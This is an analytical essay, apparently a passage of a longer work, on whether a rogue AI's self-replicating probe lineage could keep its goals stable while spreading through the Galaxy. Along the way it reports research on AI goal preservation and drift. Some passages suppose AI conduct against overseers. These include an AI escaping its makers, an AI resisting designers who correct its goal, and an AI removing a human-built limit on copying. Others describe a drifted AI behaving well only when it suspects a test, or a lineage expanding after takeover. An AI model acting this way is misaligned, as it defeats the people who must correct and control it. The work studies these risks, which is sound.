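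Kowald's other assumption, that resources are limited, still applies, but it gives a long-lived AI a reason not to waste launches on probes that will fail. Kowald also imagines probes that follow a fixed program without question. In his model, the second copy already takes 6% longer than the first. An intelligent probe could notice this and repair its tools before the loss spread.

The argument would be stronger for an AI in a hurry. An AI escaping its makers or racing a rival might launch crude probes because it could lose everything by waiting. It could radio better designs to them later, and a crude probe would then have to last only until it had built better tools. But an AI that cared mainly about the next few centuries might never send those designs, and its lineage might end much as Kowald describes.

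### Built-in limits on copying

Some designers would stop replication on purpose. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes studies from 1980 in which each machine makes a fixed number of copies, for a fixed number of generations, and then does other work. Ellery's version borrows from the Hayflick limit, which is the number of times a human cell can divide, about 50. The telomeres at the ends of the cell's chromosomes shorten with each division, and the cell stops dividing when they are too short.

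Ellery would add a tail of blank memory cells to the program. Each time before it copies itself, the machine physically removes one cell from its tail and gives its offspring a tail of the same shortened length. When the tail is gone, the machine stops copying itself. With two offspring per generation, a tail of 13 cells would limit the population to 3¹³, or about 1.6 million. He prefers physical removal to a software counter because it is harder to undo by accident.

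The weak point is a second counter that limits each machine to two offspring per generation. If that counter fails, replication can become uncontrolled, much as cancer cells escape the limit on cell division by rebuilding their telomeres. As a last defence, Ellery suggests a stored virus that would disable the machine's neural networks if it began a third copy.

This limit exists to protect the builders. In Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, Ellery presents it partly as a way to reassure a public that fears uncontrolled replication. Here, the builder is a rogue AI that wants its lineage to last. A tail of 20,000 cells would be enough to cross the Galaxy, but would run out after 10 million years of upkeep if each rebuild used up a cell. If the AI stole a design in which humans had included the limit, it could lengthen or remove the tail,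 provided it was able to redesign the probe.

The AI might still want to control how many probes exist. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that a strategic AI would see uncontrolled replication as a major risk and would expand slowly, using copying it could audit. It could limit how many probes each installation launches without limiting the number of generations. It could also give short tails to mining machines and none to the installations that carry on the lineage. Similarly, in animals, the cells that produce eggs and sperm maintain their telomeres, while most other cells don't.

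### What a silent sky can show

If error catastrophe were common, the Galaxy could contain many probe lineages that nobody on Earth would notice. A sphere 225 light-years in radius fills about six millionths of the Galaxy's disk, taking the disk as 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 thick, so a thousand of Kowald's lineages would leave more than 99% of it untouched. Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022) explains that Ellery, by contrast, would take the absence of probes to mean that there are no extraterrestrials, because he expects any technological civilisation to build them.

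The absence of probes from the Solar System is itself uncertain. When Kowald wrote, NASA's Dawn spacecraft had visited Vesta and Ceres, the two largest objects in the asteroid belt, and found no probe, but most of the Solar System remained unexplored. Ellery thinks that traces of asteroid mining would be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the argument to the whole universe. His model has three quantities: how often a galaxy launches a spreading wave, how fast the wave travels, and how early the first launches can happen. Each wave grows as a sphere and permanently transforms every galaxy it reaches. If *X* is the average number of waves, including any that starts at home, that could have reached a given galaxy by now, the chance that none has is e^(−*X*). The filled share of the universe is therefore

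*f* = 1 − e^(−*X*).

The universe is half full when *X* is 0.69 and 99.9% full when *X* is 6.9, so ten times as many launches take it from half full to almost completely full.

Launches from very few galaxies are enough to fill half the universe. The earlier figure of 1 galaxy in 240,000 is Kipping's most cautious case, with waves at a tenth of light speed and no launches until 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. If launches can begin at 4.5 billion years, 1 galaxy in a million is enough. If the waves travel at close to light speed, 1 in a billion is enough.

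Kipping leaves out probe mutations to keep the model simple, and his waves never die out. His calculation therefore limits only the number of launches that lead to lasting expansion, which is the number of launches multiplied by the share whose lineages survive. One launch per million galaxies, if every lineage lasted, would fill as much of the universe as one launch per thousand galaxies if only one lineage in a thousand lasted. We would see the same silence whether nobody launched or every lineage collapsed early. The silence also fits lineages that spread quietly, as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* proposes. Without an independent estimate of how often launches happen, nobody can use the silence to work out how long a lineage from Earth would last.

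Observers like us could not arise in a region that such a wave had already transformed, so even if lasting lineages had filled 99.9% of the universe, we would find ourselves in one of the remaining gaps. Kipping points out that if we follow one common rule and treat ourselves as a random sample of the observers who actually exist, our being in an empty region tells us little about how full the universe is. Another rule gives more weight to possible universes with more observers. If observers and launches become more common together, this second rule favours a universe about 63% full. Kipping calls that calculation heuristic and notes that no theory of how to reason about such cases is settled.

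## How goals could change although every copy is exact

A hash check shows that a child probe starts with the same program as its parent, but the program only partly determines how the probe acts. Each probe has to learn about the star system it enters, and it may redesign its machinery and software as it learns. It will also meet situations that its goal does not cover. As Forethought points out, error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but it can't prevent changes that come from running them correctly.

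Suppose the original AI wants as many computers as possible to be running. A million years later, one of its installations discovers a kind of matter that processes information naturally. The tape doesn't specify whether this counts as a computer. Two installations with identical tapes could reach different answers because they had learned different things, and one might then dismantle matter that the other was protecting.

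### Why an agent would guard its present goal

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their goals from modification. An agent judges every action by its current goal, including the action of changing that goal. The change would usually be a bad choice because the future agent would work for something else. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, it would spend its future destroying what it now values, so it has good reason to prevent the change.

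Omohundro allows three exceptions to his claim that agents will protect their goals from change. A goal may refer to its own stored form, as when an agent wants its goal register to read zero. A goal may take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. An agent may also gain by adding a desire for revenge, because an enemy who can inspect its goals will then believe its threats. Omohundro calls these cases odd, but the second and third could arise in a probe lineage. Bulky storage, such as the magnetic cores that Ellery proposes, would leave little memory to spare, and installations with rivals would have a use for credible threats.

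*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned the argument into theorems. The agent in the paper has a utility function, which scores each outcome from 0 to 1, and at every step the agent can replace that function with any other. It plans by adding up future scores, and each step of delay multiplies a score by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1. Whether the agent keeps its goal depends on how it calculates this sum.

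They use the example of a chess-playing AI that finds a bug that lets it make its utility function always return 1. For illustration, suppose γ is 0.9 and the AI wins 60% of its games while it tries to win and 10% if it stops trying. The values below count from the next game.

| Type of agent | How it values the future | Value if it changes its goal | Value if it keeps its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
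| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have then | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that it will go on playing as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present function, predicting how it will really play | 1 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent sees no difference and might make the change by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. If *u* is its present utility function, it gives an action *a* the value

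*Q*(*a*) = *u*(result of *a*) + γ*V*,

where *V* is the value, again by *u*, of everything its next version will actually do.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if the first version of a realistic agent chooses optimally, every later version also chooses optimally by the first version's utility function. A version that chooses optimally by that function will not pick a successor that would score worse on it than an available alternative. The successor therefore chooses optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to its own choice of successor. The agent can still rewrite itself, perhaps to run faster, but only in ways that don't lower its score on the original function.

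This proof covers any number of generations, but it makes the strong assumptions that the agent always finds the best action, knows what each change to itself will do, and cannot be altered by anyone else. The theorem also allows an agent to keep its goal but tamper with its inputs, such as a chess AI that alters the board program to report wins. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to maximise a reward at each step, as in reinforcement learning, may become hedonistic. After giving itself the maximum reward, such an agent might care only about staying in operation. It could still run a lineage, but it would no longer pursue its original goal.

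Discounting weakens the case for goal stability over long periods. At a rate of 0.1% a year, an outcome 100,000 years away counts for less than 10⁻⁴³ of the same outcome today. In the model, keeping a goal takes no resources, so the agent keeps it anyway. A real AI would have to spend resources on checks, and with that discount rate it would run only those that matter within the next several thousand years. Each later version would make the same calculation, so small changes that no version found worth preventing could add up.

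Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent would also resist designers who tried to correct a badly specified goal, and that an agent meant to learn its goal over time would want to stop learning.

### Trusting a redesigned successor

The realistic agent in the theorem knows how its successor will behave, but a real AI has to find out, and the most demanding method is proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

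Suppose each agent acts only when it can prove the action safe. Before building a successor with the same rule, it must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both reason from the same axioms, the parent must prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion about safety. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this system can prove X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. The parent therefore can't give general approval even to an exact copy of itself.

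The parent could give its successor weaker axioms, which it can prove sound, but each generation would then be weaker than the one before. An AI might start with 2 million extra axioms, each stating that the system below it is sound, and use up one at every rebuild for a billion years. The supply would eventually run out, like the tail of memory cells on Ellery's probes.

An AI that accepts good evidence instead of proof avoids the problem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not obstruct agents that reason with probabilities. They also sketch results in which agents that maximise expected utility pass on their properties. In practice, an AI might also accept an exact duplicate without proof, because it can expect the duplicate to act as it would, but a new design would be harder to accept this way.

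Small risks accumulate over many redesigns. If each redesign has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the goal, the chance of at least one change in 2 million redesigns is 86%. To keep that chance below 1%, the AI would have to make such a mistake less than once in 200 million redesigns. If it redesigned its probes only 100 times in its whole history, an error rate of one in 10,000 would keep the chance below 1%. A lineage that had already found every useful technology could rebuild from the same plans indefinitely.

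No general method can determine which redesigns are safe improvements. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that whether a change improves a program is undecidable in general, though an AI may still be able to prove it in particular cases. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will help. An AI that followed this rule would miss many improvements because it couldn't prove that they would help. The paper reports that current self-improving systems do without such proofs and rely mainly on statistical estimates and measured performance. Performance tests might show that a new mining program digs faster but would reveal little about its goals.

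### Goals that depend on a discarded model of the world

Even an AI that never redesigned its software would revise its beliefs, and its goal may depend on them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent learned classical physics, so it understands temperature as the motion of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its model of the world may not contain them. The agent has to translate its goal into the new model's terms before pursuing it.

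De Blanc's method looks for two maps between the old model and the new one, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. It measures how badly each model, using the maps, predicts the results of actions and what the agent will see, and it adjusts the maps to reduce the total error. The agent can then score any state in the new model by finding the matching states in the old one.

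He tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. It split the new middle position about equally between the old second and third. If the goal had been to stand in the third of four positions, this translation would have given full value to the fourth of five and about half to the middle. That is sensible, but the original goal does not make it the only correct translation.

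Identical probes could diverge at this point. De Blanc's program started each run from random values and reached several different solutions, and he chose the best. Two installations that ran such a search separately might settle on different translations, and each one's hash checks would then protect its own version. De Blanc suggests specifying a goal for one model and translating it into a family of possible models before switching the agent on. A rogue AI could do this before launch so that every probe carried the same translations, but only for models it had thought of.

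De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and would require too much computation for large models. A goal defined by the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, would need no translation, but he rejects this option because the agent may manipulate the signal. Such a goal would also divide a lineage from the start, because each installation would care about its own signal.

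### Goals spread through a network

Everitt and colleagues' agents keep their utility function separate from everything else. Humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and Forethought warns that AI systems may do the same. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that values are mostly implicit and can't be written as a utility function. An organism judges good and bad through many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different situations, and no single formula combines them. This argument comes from biology, and a designed AI might have a simpler structure. But an AI that learned its values from human text could have inherited some of this complexity.

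In a neural network, knowledge and goals may depend on the same billions of numbers, called weights. Training the network on a new task adjusts many weights at once, so learning to mine an unfamiliar asteroid might also slightly change how the AI ranks its goals. A hash check can't distinguish the harmful change from the useful one, because both alter the weights.

Omohundro expects an AI to work out what its goals are and write them down as an explicit utility function. If *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is right, some of the original values would be lost when it did so. An AI that wrote the function before launch would at least give every probe the same one. If it left the task to its installations, each might write a different one.

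Forethought is more hopeful about preventing the change. Human values shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, probably because these shifts helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Developers who understood how training produces goals could leave most of these causes out of an AI. But the makers of a misaligned AI evidently lacked some of that understanding.

The AI could also freeze its weights and keep what it learns in a separate memory. Every installation would then run the same network, but each one's behaviour would still depend on what its memory contained.

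### Drift measured in present systems

Many present AI agents are built on language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. The network's weights normally stay fixed while the agent works, and its goal is usually a written instruction at the start of a record that grows as it works. Its behaviour can therefore drift from that goal without any change in the stored network.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The instructions set a goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The model then received news reports and emails that pushed it towards the opposite goal without ever ordering it to switch. The drift score is the fall in the share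 of the budget that the model invested in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gives a score of 0.2.

When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the model that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

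In a harder test, models had to pursue profit for a time as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, some of which had 64 rounds of profit-seeking and over 90,000 tokens (word fragments), but it sometimes failed to sell shares that no longer fitted its goal.

The length of the record explained little of the drift. Drift was much lower when the researchers replaced the profit-seeking rounds with a meaningless message of equal length. When they filled the record with nonsense replies, drift grew with the number of replies. Arike and colleagues conclude that models tend to repeat patterns of behaviour in their records, although they call this second result only suggestive. By analogy, a probe that had mined for 10,000 years as a means to another goal would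 have a long record of mining to imitate.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models. Over 30 rounds, all of them kept to the profit goal apart from minor fluctuations. The models then continued for ten more rounds from the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept consistently to the original goal.

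When the inherited record was longer and included a switch of goals, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten rounds. Most other models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the shares their predecessor had bought. In a second simulation, where the models ranked emergency room patients, most recovered fully after the handover, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

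If an installation replaced a drifted AI with a clean copy, the copy would have the original weights and pass its hash check. But it would need its predecessor's records to run the installation, and it might pick up the drift from them.

Old records can also interfere with a legitimate change of goal. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the instructions partway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. An installation with a long history might likewise fail to adopt a new goal sent by the original AI.

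Training can pass on a change that nobody can see in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continues sequences of numbers, and then train a "student" model on those numbers. The numbers never mention cats, but the student sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

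According to the 2026 paper, subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small addition to a network instead of adjusting all its weights. If so, an AI could avoid the effect by training its successors differently. This explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI gives no details of how its training service works. If the effect also occurs with other training methods, an installation whose goals had drifted could pass them to a successor through data that looked harmless to every inspector.

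Zhang and colleagues describe a related danger called model collapse, in which successive models trained on their predecessors' output lose variety. Copying the weights exactly avoids both problems, so they would matter mainly when an installation trained a new design.

These experiments show that exact copies of a network can pursue different goals because their records differ, but not how often this would happen in a far more capable AI. The tasks offered a simple choice between two goals set by written instructions, whereas a rogue AI's goals would probably come from its training. A more capable AI might also notice that it was drifting and correct itself. The newer models did resist pressure better than the older ones, although Menon and colleagues also gave them clearer instructions.

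A few hundred successful runs are far too few to show that a model is as reliable as a lineage would need. If a model never fails in 240 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2% per run, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 2 million rebuilds would include about 24,000 failures. Showing by tests alone that the rate was below one in 2 million would take about 6 million runs without a failure.

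### Resets, votes, tests and forbidden questions

In their Forethought study, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that a single AI may drift, and ask how an institution of many AIs could keep its goals anyway.

One remedy is to restore a copy of the original AI, which has had no experiences that could change its goal. An installation could wake such a copy for each important decision, explain the situation and follow its ruling. After a million years the explanation would be long, and whoever wrote it could influence the ruling. Forethought suggests waking several copies, giving each the evidence in a different order to check that the order doesn't affect the ruling, and letting some of them advise on how to brief the others. Frequent resets also destroy useful experience. When work needs long experience, an experienced AI could do it while less experienced copies supervise and block any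 catastrophic action.

Copies can also vote. If each of eleven copies has an independent 1% chance of drifting, the chance that a majority drift is about 4 in 10 billion. Running eleven copies takes eleven times as much computing as running one, so a probe with limited power might hold votes only on major decisions. As with stored bits, voting fails if the errors are shared, and one argument might persuade every copy of the same mind.

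The institution could also keep re-testing its AIs in simulated situations, especially emergencies. A drifted AI might behave well whenever it suspected a test, but testers at least as capable as the AI could work out what would give the test away. Some situations are still impossible to fake. For example, an AI might plan to misbehave only when it sees the factors of a certain enormous number, which the testers could not find even though the AI could easily check them. Very long experiences would also take a lot of computation to simulate.

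Forethought suggests filling these gaps with tools that read an AI's goals from its internal computations. It thinks an institution willing to pay for this could, more likely than not, develop AIs that are easy to read. But a probe that relied on such tools would need spare computers and a good understanding of its own network.

The last remedy is to avoid dangerous thoughts. If an argument makes fresh copies disagree, the installation can stop considering it, choose a safe option that is not the best, and use a simple AI to block the argument in future. A stricter institution could give up philosophy, or stop developing technology altogether. Forethought notes that stopping technology too early could trap a civilisation on Earth until the planet becomes uninhabitable. A lineage that already held the Galaxy could stop safely, unless it met a rival that had kept developing technology.

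Forethought would prefer one central source to interpret a complicated goal, as far as communication delays allow, because separate interpreters might develop slightly different values and come into conflict. But an answer could take up to 200,000 years to arrive after a question is sent, so each star or group of nearby stars would need its own restored copies to interpret the goal. Even if none of these copies drifted, they might interpret it differently in new cases because they had received different briefings.

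A change in goals would not necessarily divide the lineage. Forethought considers it possible that careful reflection leads agents with very different starting values to similar conclusions. If so, installations that kept reflecting would abandon their original goal but end up agreeing with one another. If some refused to reflect, they would keep the original goal, and the lineage would split into two groups.

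Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less certain about preventing drift than about preserving information. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but also of no argument that rules out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving alien civilisations aside, and they regard a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust. These are personal judgements about what is possible, and nobody has tested such an institution.

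### What a rogue AI may lack

These estimates apply to an institution that dominates its world and already knows how to give AI systems the goals it chooses. With no serious rivals, it can use slow, expensive methods and study each system at length. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explicitly leave aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover.

A rogue AI can copy itself to produce helpers that share its goals, but only if those goals do not refer to their holder. Forethought warns that emulated copies of one person might come into conflict because each would want its own happiness. Copying also doesn't help when the AI wants a more capable successor. It must then give a new system the goals it intends, which its makers failed to do, and it may understand its own network no better than they did. It could postpone the redesign until it had learned more, but an AI fleeing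 its makers might not have time.

A lineage could also become stable after a period of drift. Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* describes lock-in as a state in which some feature of the future, such as the goals of those in power, has become very unlikely to change. He argues that a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to adopt it, while even a few years under a government that favours it could make it permanent. In a lineage, lock-in could make differences between branches permanent. Suppose a drifting branch has a 1% chance in every 1,000 years of deciding to fix its goals for good. Half of such branches would do so within about 69,000 years, far less than the lineage needs to cross the Galaxy. Each would preserve whatever goals it had by then, so the methods that protect a goal from drift would also prevent the branches from returning to shared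 goals.

Karnofsky says he is far from confident in this reasoning. He expects technology to remove many causes of change in human societies, including ageing, death and natural disasters. He thinks competition between societies is the cause most likely to remain, because a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from outside.

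## Whether selection at the frontier would favour changed probes

Branches of a lineage can also compete with each other. An unclaimed star goes to whichever branch reaches it first, so a branch that spreads faster will end up with more of the Galaxy, whatever its goals. If a change in goals makes a branch spread faster, natural selection will favour that change even though no installation planned it.

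Selection acts on a change in a probe only if the probe's offspring inherit the change and it affects how many stars their descendants settle. A badly cast fuel tank may slow a probe, but the probe's offspring don't inherit the fault. A probe that switches from calculating digits of pi to searching for prime numbers may pass on its new goal, but the goal doesn't help it reach the next star.

The prime-seekers could still become common by luck, for example if dust destroyed most of the other probes. Biologists call such chance changes in the share of each type genetic drift, or random drift. Unlike goal drift, it does not change any individual probe. Its direction is also random, whereas selection consistently favours the types that spread faster.

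### Hanson's burning frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out what a frontier would look like after a long period of selection. He assumes that colonies have different values and are free to act on them, and that nobody can enforce a claim to a star before reaching it. He also assumes that every colony has the same unchanging technology, so branches differ only in how they use it.

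In his model, a colony grows by using up local resources and then launches *N* probes. On average, one in every *A* probes survives the flight, so each colony founds *N*/*A* new ones. If this number is greater than 1 at the leading edge, a colony there could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, lose more probes, and still found at least one new colony on average. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. The process stops only when *N*/*A* = 1, meaning that only one of a colony's probes survives on average.

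Frontier colonies would also put far more resources into tougher probes. If the danger per light-year is constant and one plain probe in a trillion survives the flight, then halving that danger would let one in a million survive. A colony should therefore be willing to put up to a million times as many resources into each tougher probe.

If Hanson's assumptions hold, colonies at the frontier will end up devoting everything they can to speed and onward launches, whatever the original AI wanted. He compares them to a wildfire that burns the easy fuel and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonies that fall behind but keep the same preferences will chase the frontier instead of building anything lasting.

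In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) gives at least a 5% chance that such assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years. He also describes how a strong central government could prevent the outcome by holding every colonist to one standard personality for a million years, with each colonist stopping its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self from changing. Humans would find that hard to arrange, but a probe lineage of checked copies would start out close to it.

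The centre can punish a deviant branch only while it can catch it. Suppose a branch advances at 10% of light speed and has a head start of 1,000 years. If the centre then develops probes that fly at 50% of light speed, they catch the branch after 250 years, 125 light-years from home. If technology has stopped improving and both sides move at the same speed, the centre's probes never catch the branch.

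### Chance at the edge of a bacterial colony

Hanson assumes that selection has had enough time to act. Microbes growing on a laboratory dish give some idea of how a spreading population changes before that point.

In a well-mixed population of *N* individuals, random drift typically takes about *N* generations to make one type take over or vanish, according to Physics Today. For 10¹¹ installations that rebuild every 500 years, this would take about 50 trillion years. Drift is much faster in an expanding population, because only the individuals at the edge have new territory to fill.

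Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, mixed two strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that were identical except for a fluorescent marker. They put a drop of about a million cells on a dish and watched it grow for four days. Although neither strain had an advantage, the outer part of the colony split into single-colour sectors. Only a band about 0.07 millimetres wide at the edge was still growing, so the pattern behind it no longer changed, and chance among a small number of cells determined which strain filled the territory ahead.

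The boundaries between sectors wander as the colony grows. When two boundaries meet, the sector between them loses its place at the edge for good. Hallatschek and Nelson (2008) modelled the boundaries as random walks in *Life at the front of an expanding population*. On a straight front, one sector eventually takes over. A round front keeps lengthening, which carries the boundaries apart, so several sectors can survive indefinitely.

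A lineage that spreads outwards from one star has a round front. Random drift would therefore have most of its effect in the first few hops, when only a handful of colonies make up the whole front. A change in one of the first six colonies could spread to about a sixth of the Galaxy even if it gave no advantage.

Hallatschek and Nelson also found that selection is poor at removing harmful mutations at an expanding edge, where slower variants can hold their place for a while by luck. Above a certain mutation rate, the population at the front steadily gets worse. That rate can be much lower than the limit for a well-mixed population, the case Eigen's threshold describes. A lineage that relied on competition to remove bad copies might therefore need more accurate copying than Eigen's formula suggests, though one that destroyed bad copies before they started would avoid the problem.

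### How much territory a faster branch would take

Korolev, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies*, worked out the shape of the sector that a faster strain carves out of a flat, round colony. Suppose the original front advances at speed *v* and the variant at *v*′. In a time *t*, the original moves outwards by *vt*, while the variant covers the longer distance *v*′*t* along the slanting boundary between them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the variant gains √(*v*′² − *v*²) × *t* sideways. The same sideways distance covers a smaller angle as the circle grows, so the sector widens more and more slowly. If the variant arises at distance *r*₀ from the centre, then by the time the front reaches distance *r*, the sector extends on each side by an angle, in radians, of

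√((*v*′/*v*)² − 1) × ln(*r*/*r*₀).

For a variant that is 1% faster, the square root is 0.142. If it arises 5 light-years out and the front has reached 50,000 light-years, the logarithm is 9.2 and the half-angle is 1.31 radians. A half-circle is 3.14 radians, so the variant holds 42% of the front. The table gives the share for other cases.

| Speed advantage | Share of the front at 50,000 light-years if the variant arises 5 light-years out | Share if it arises 5,000 light-years out |
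|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 3% |
| 1% | 42% | 10% |
| 10% | all of it | 34% |

A faster branch's sideways speed grows roughly with the square root of its speed advantage, so a branch that is only 1% faster still spreads sideways at 14% of the front's speed. At a 10% advantage, the two edges of its sector meet on the far side about 4,700 light-years out and enclose the original branch. At 1%, they would not meet until 21 billion light-years out, farther than any probe launched today can ever travel.

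The outcome also depends on how often faster variants arise. By the same formula, a 1% faster branch reaches a star at the edge of the Galaxy first if it arises anywhere in a region behind that star covering about 2% of the disk. At the local density of stars, that region contains about 700 million stars. If one settlement in a billion produces such a branch, faster branches make up about half of the final front. At a rate of one in 100 million, they make up 99.9% of it, and at one in 100 billion, less than 1%.

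Random damage would get past a working hash check at a rate far below any of these, so faithful copying leaves selection almost nothing to act on. Learning and redesign are a greater risk. Only some goal changes would make a branch spread faster, but no test of a present AI system comes close to showing that its goals change less than once in a billion copyings.

Korolev and colleagues tested the formula on baker's yeast, using a mutant that grew faster because it lacked a mating system. The edges of its sectors closely matched the predicted curves. The mutant's estimated advantage was 23% from sectors in round colonies, 17% from colliding colonies and 17% to 18% from growth in liquid. The mutant may have grown over the top of its rival, which would make its sectors look too wide. The formula also fitted a bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. It is therefore well supported for microbes on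 a dish, but its use for probes rests on analogy.

### Where a galaxy differs from a colony

The formula assumes that each type advances at a constant speed and can't enter territory that the other already holds. Unlike yeast cells, which can't jump over their neighbours, a probe can fly past an occupied star. A branch shut in behind a faster one could therefore still aim for unclaimed stars beyond it, though it would often arrive too late. If the original AI launches probes directly at every star in the Galaxy, there is no continuous front along which a variant's territory could widen.

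Installations can also exchange designs. If one invents a better engine, it can radio the plans to the others, and the message will overtake a front moving at a tenth of light speed. The original branch could then match the improvement. Sharing designs would not remove an advantage that comes from different goals, however. A branch willing to strip every planet for fuel would stay ahead of one that refuses, even if both know how.

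The figures for early variants are rough. Until the front is about 500 light-years out, it is a sphere within the thickness of the Galaxy's disk. A 1% faster variant that arises at 5 light-years gains a half-angle of 0.65 radians by then, which is 21% of a circle but only 10% of the surface of a sphere. On the other hand, the formula treats the variant as starting from a point, although a single colony 5 light-years out already occupies about a sixth of the front. Adding that sixth would raise the 42% to about 58%.

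A galaxy is also less uniform than a dish. In *How Obstacles Perturb Population Fronts and Alter Their Genetic Structure*, Möbius, Murray and Nelson (2015) printed patterns of bacteria and watched a virus spread through them. Isolated obstacles distorted the virus's front for a long time and strengthened random drift. Dust clouds or regions with few stars might do the same to a front of probes, so that which branch gets through depends more on luck.

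### Whether there is any speed left to gain

The light-speed limit protects the original branch from faster rivals only when its front already moves at very nearly the speed of light. At 99% of light speed, a rival can be at most about 1% faster, but that is enough to take 42% of the front if the rival arises early. At 99.99%, an early rival could take at most about 4%. Going faster also takes more energy, and a probe at 99.9% of light speed needs 3.5 times as much per kilogram as one at 99%.

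Slower fronts are more exposed to this selection. If copying takes 500 years and each flight takes 50, a branch that saves about five and a half years at every stop is 1% faster. It could save that time by inspecting its machinery less carefully, since measuring and testing a whole factory might take years. Dropping a hash check would save almost nothing.

Selection could favour such carelessness even when it is eventually fatal. Suppose a careful branch takes 1,000 years to make each copy and never wears out, while a crude branch follows Kowald's model, in which the first copy takes 500 years and each later one takes longer. If each flight takes 500 years, as in his model, the crude branch stays ahead for the first 21 hops, or about 31,000 years, and takes stars that the careful branch could have settled. The careful branch overtakes it at the 22nd hop, and the crude branch stops spreading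 within 225 light-years.

Once technology reaches its limit, selection may work against change. Hanson assumes that after a million years of searching, colonists will find few further improvements and will all have much the same designs. If every branch at the frontier already uses the fastest strategy, a branch that changes its strategy will slow down and fall behind. Selection then keeps the behaviour of frontier probes constant, but their goals can still change, because a change that has no effect on how fast they spread can become common by chance.

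The number of generations also limits selection. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches involve too few generations for faster types to build up. However, *Space races* points out that the direct-launch model was not designed to maximise speed, so competition within a civilisation might cause that civilisation to spread in some other way.

### Goals that can wait

An AI can also expand as fast as branches that care only about spreading, which takes away their advantage. Suppose one branch wants only to settle more stars, while another wants to fill the Galaxy with computers. The second branch can copy the first one's strategy, launching probes as fast as it can and building nothing else until its installations are too far behind the frontier to help it expand. It then turns the remaining resources of their stars into computers.

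A probe needs a large program and a store of technical knowledge in any case, so one more directive about what to do later adds almost no weight. The directive could even be to wait for orders that follow behind the frontier. Suppose it slows the probe by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, the probe is a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is far less than the variation that uneven spacing between stars would cause. By the sector formula, a rival that was faster by that amount from 5 light-years out would gain about four millionths of the front. In endless space even that advantage would win eventually, but the expansion of the universe limits how far the probes can travel.

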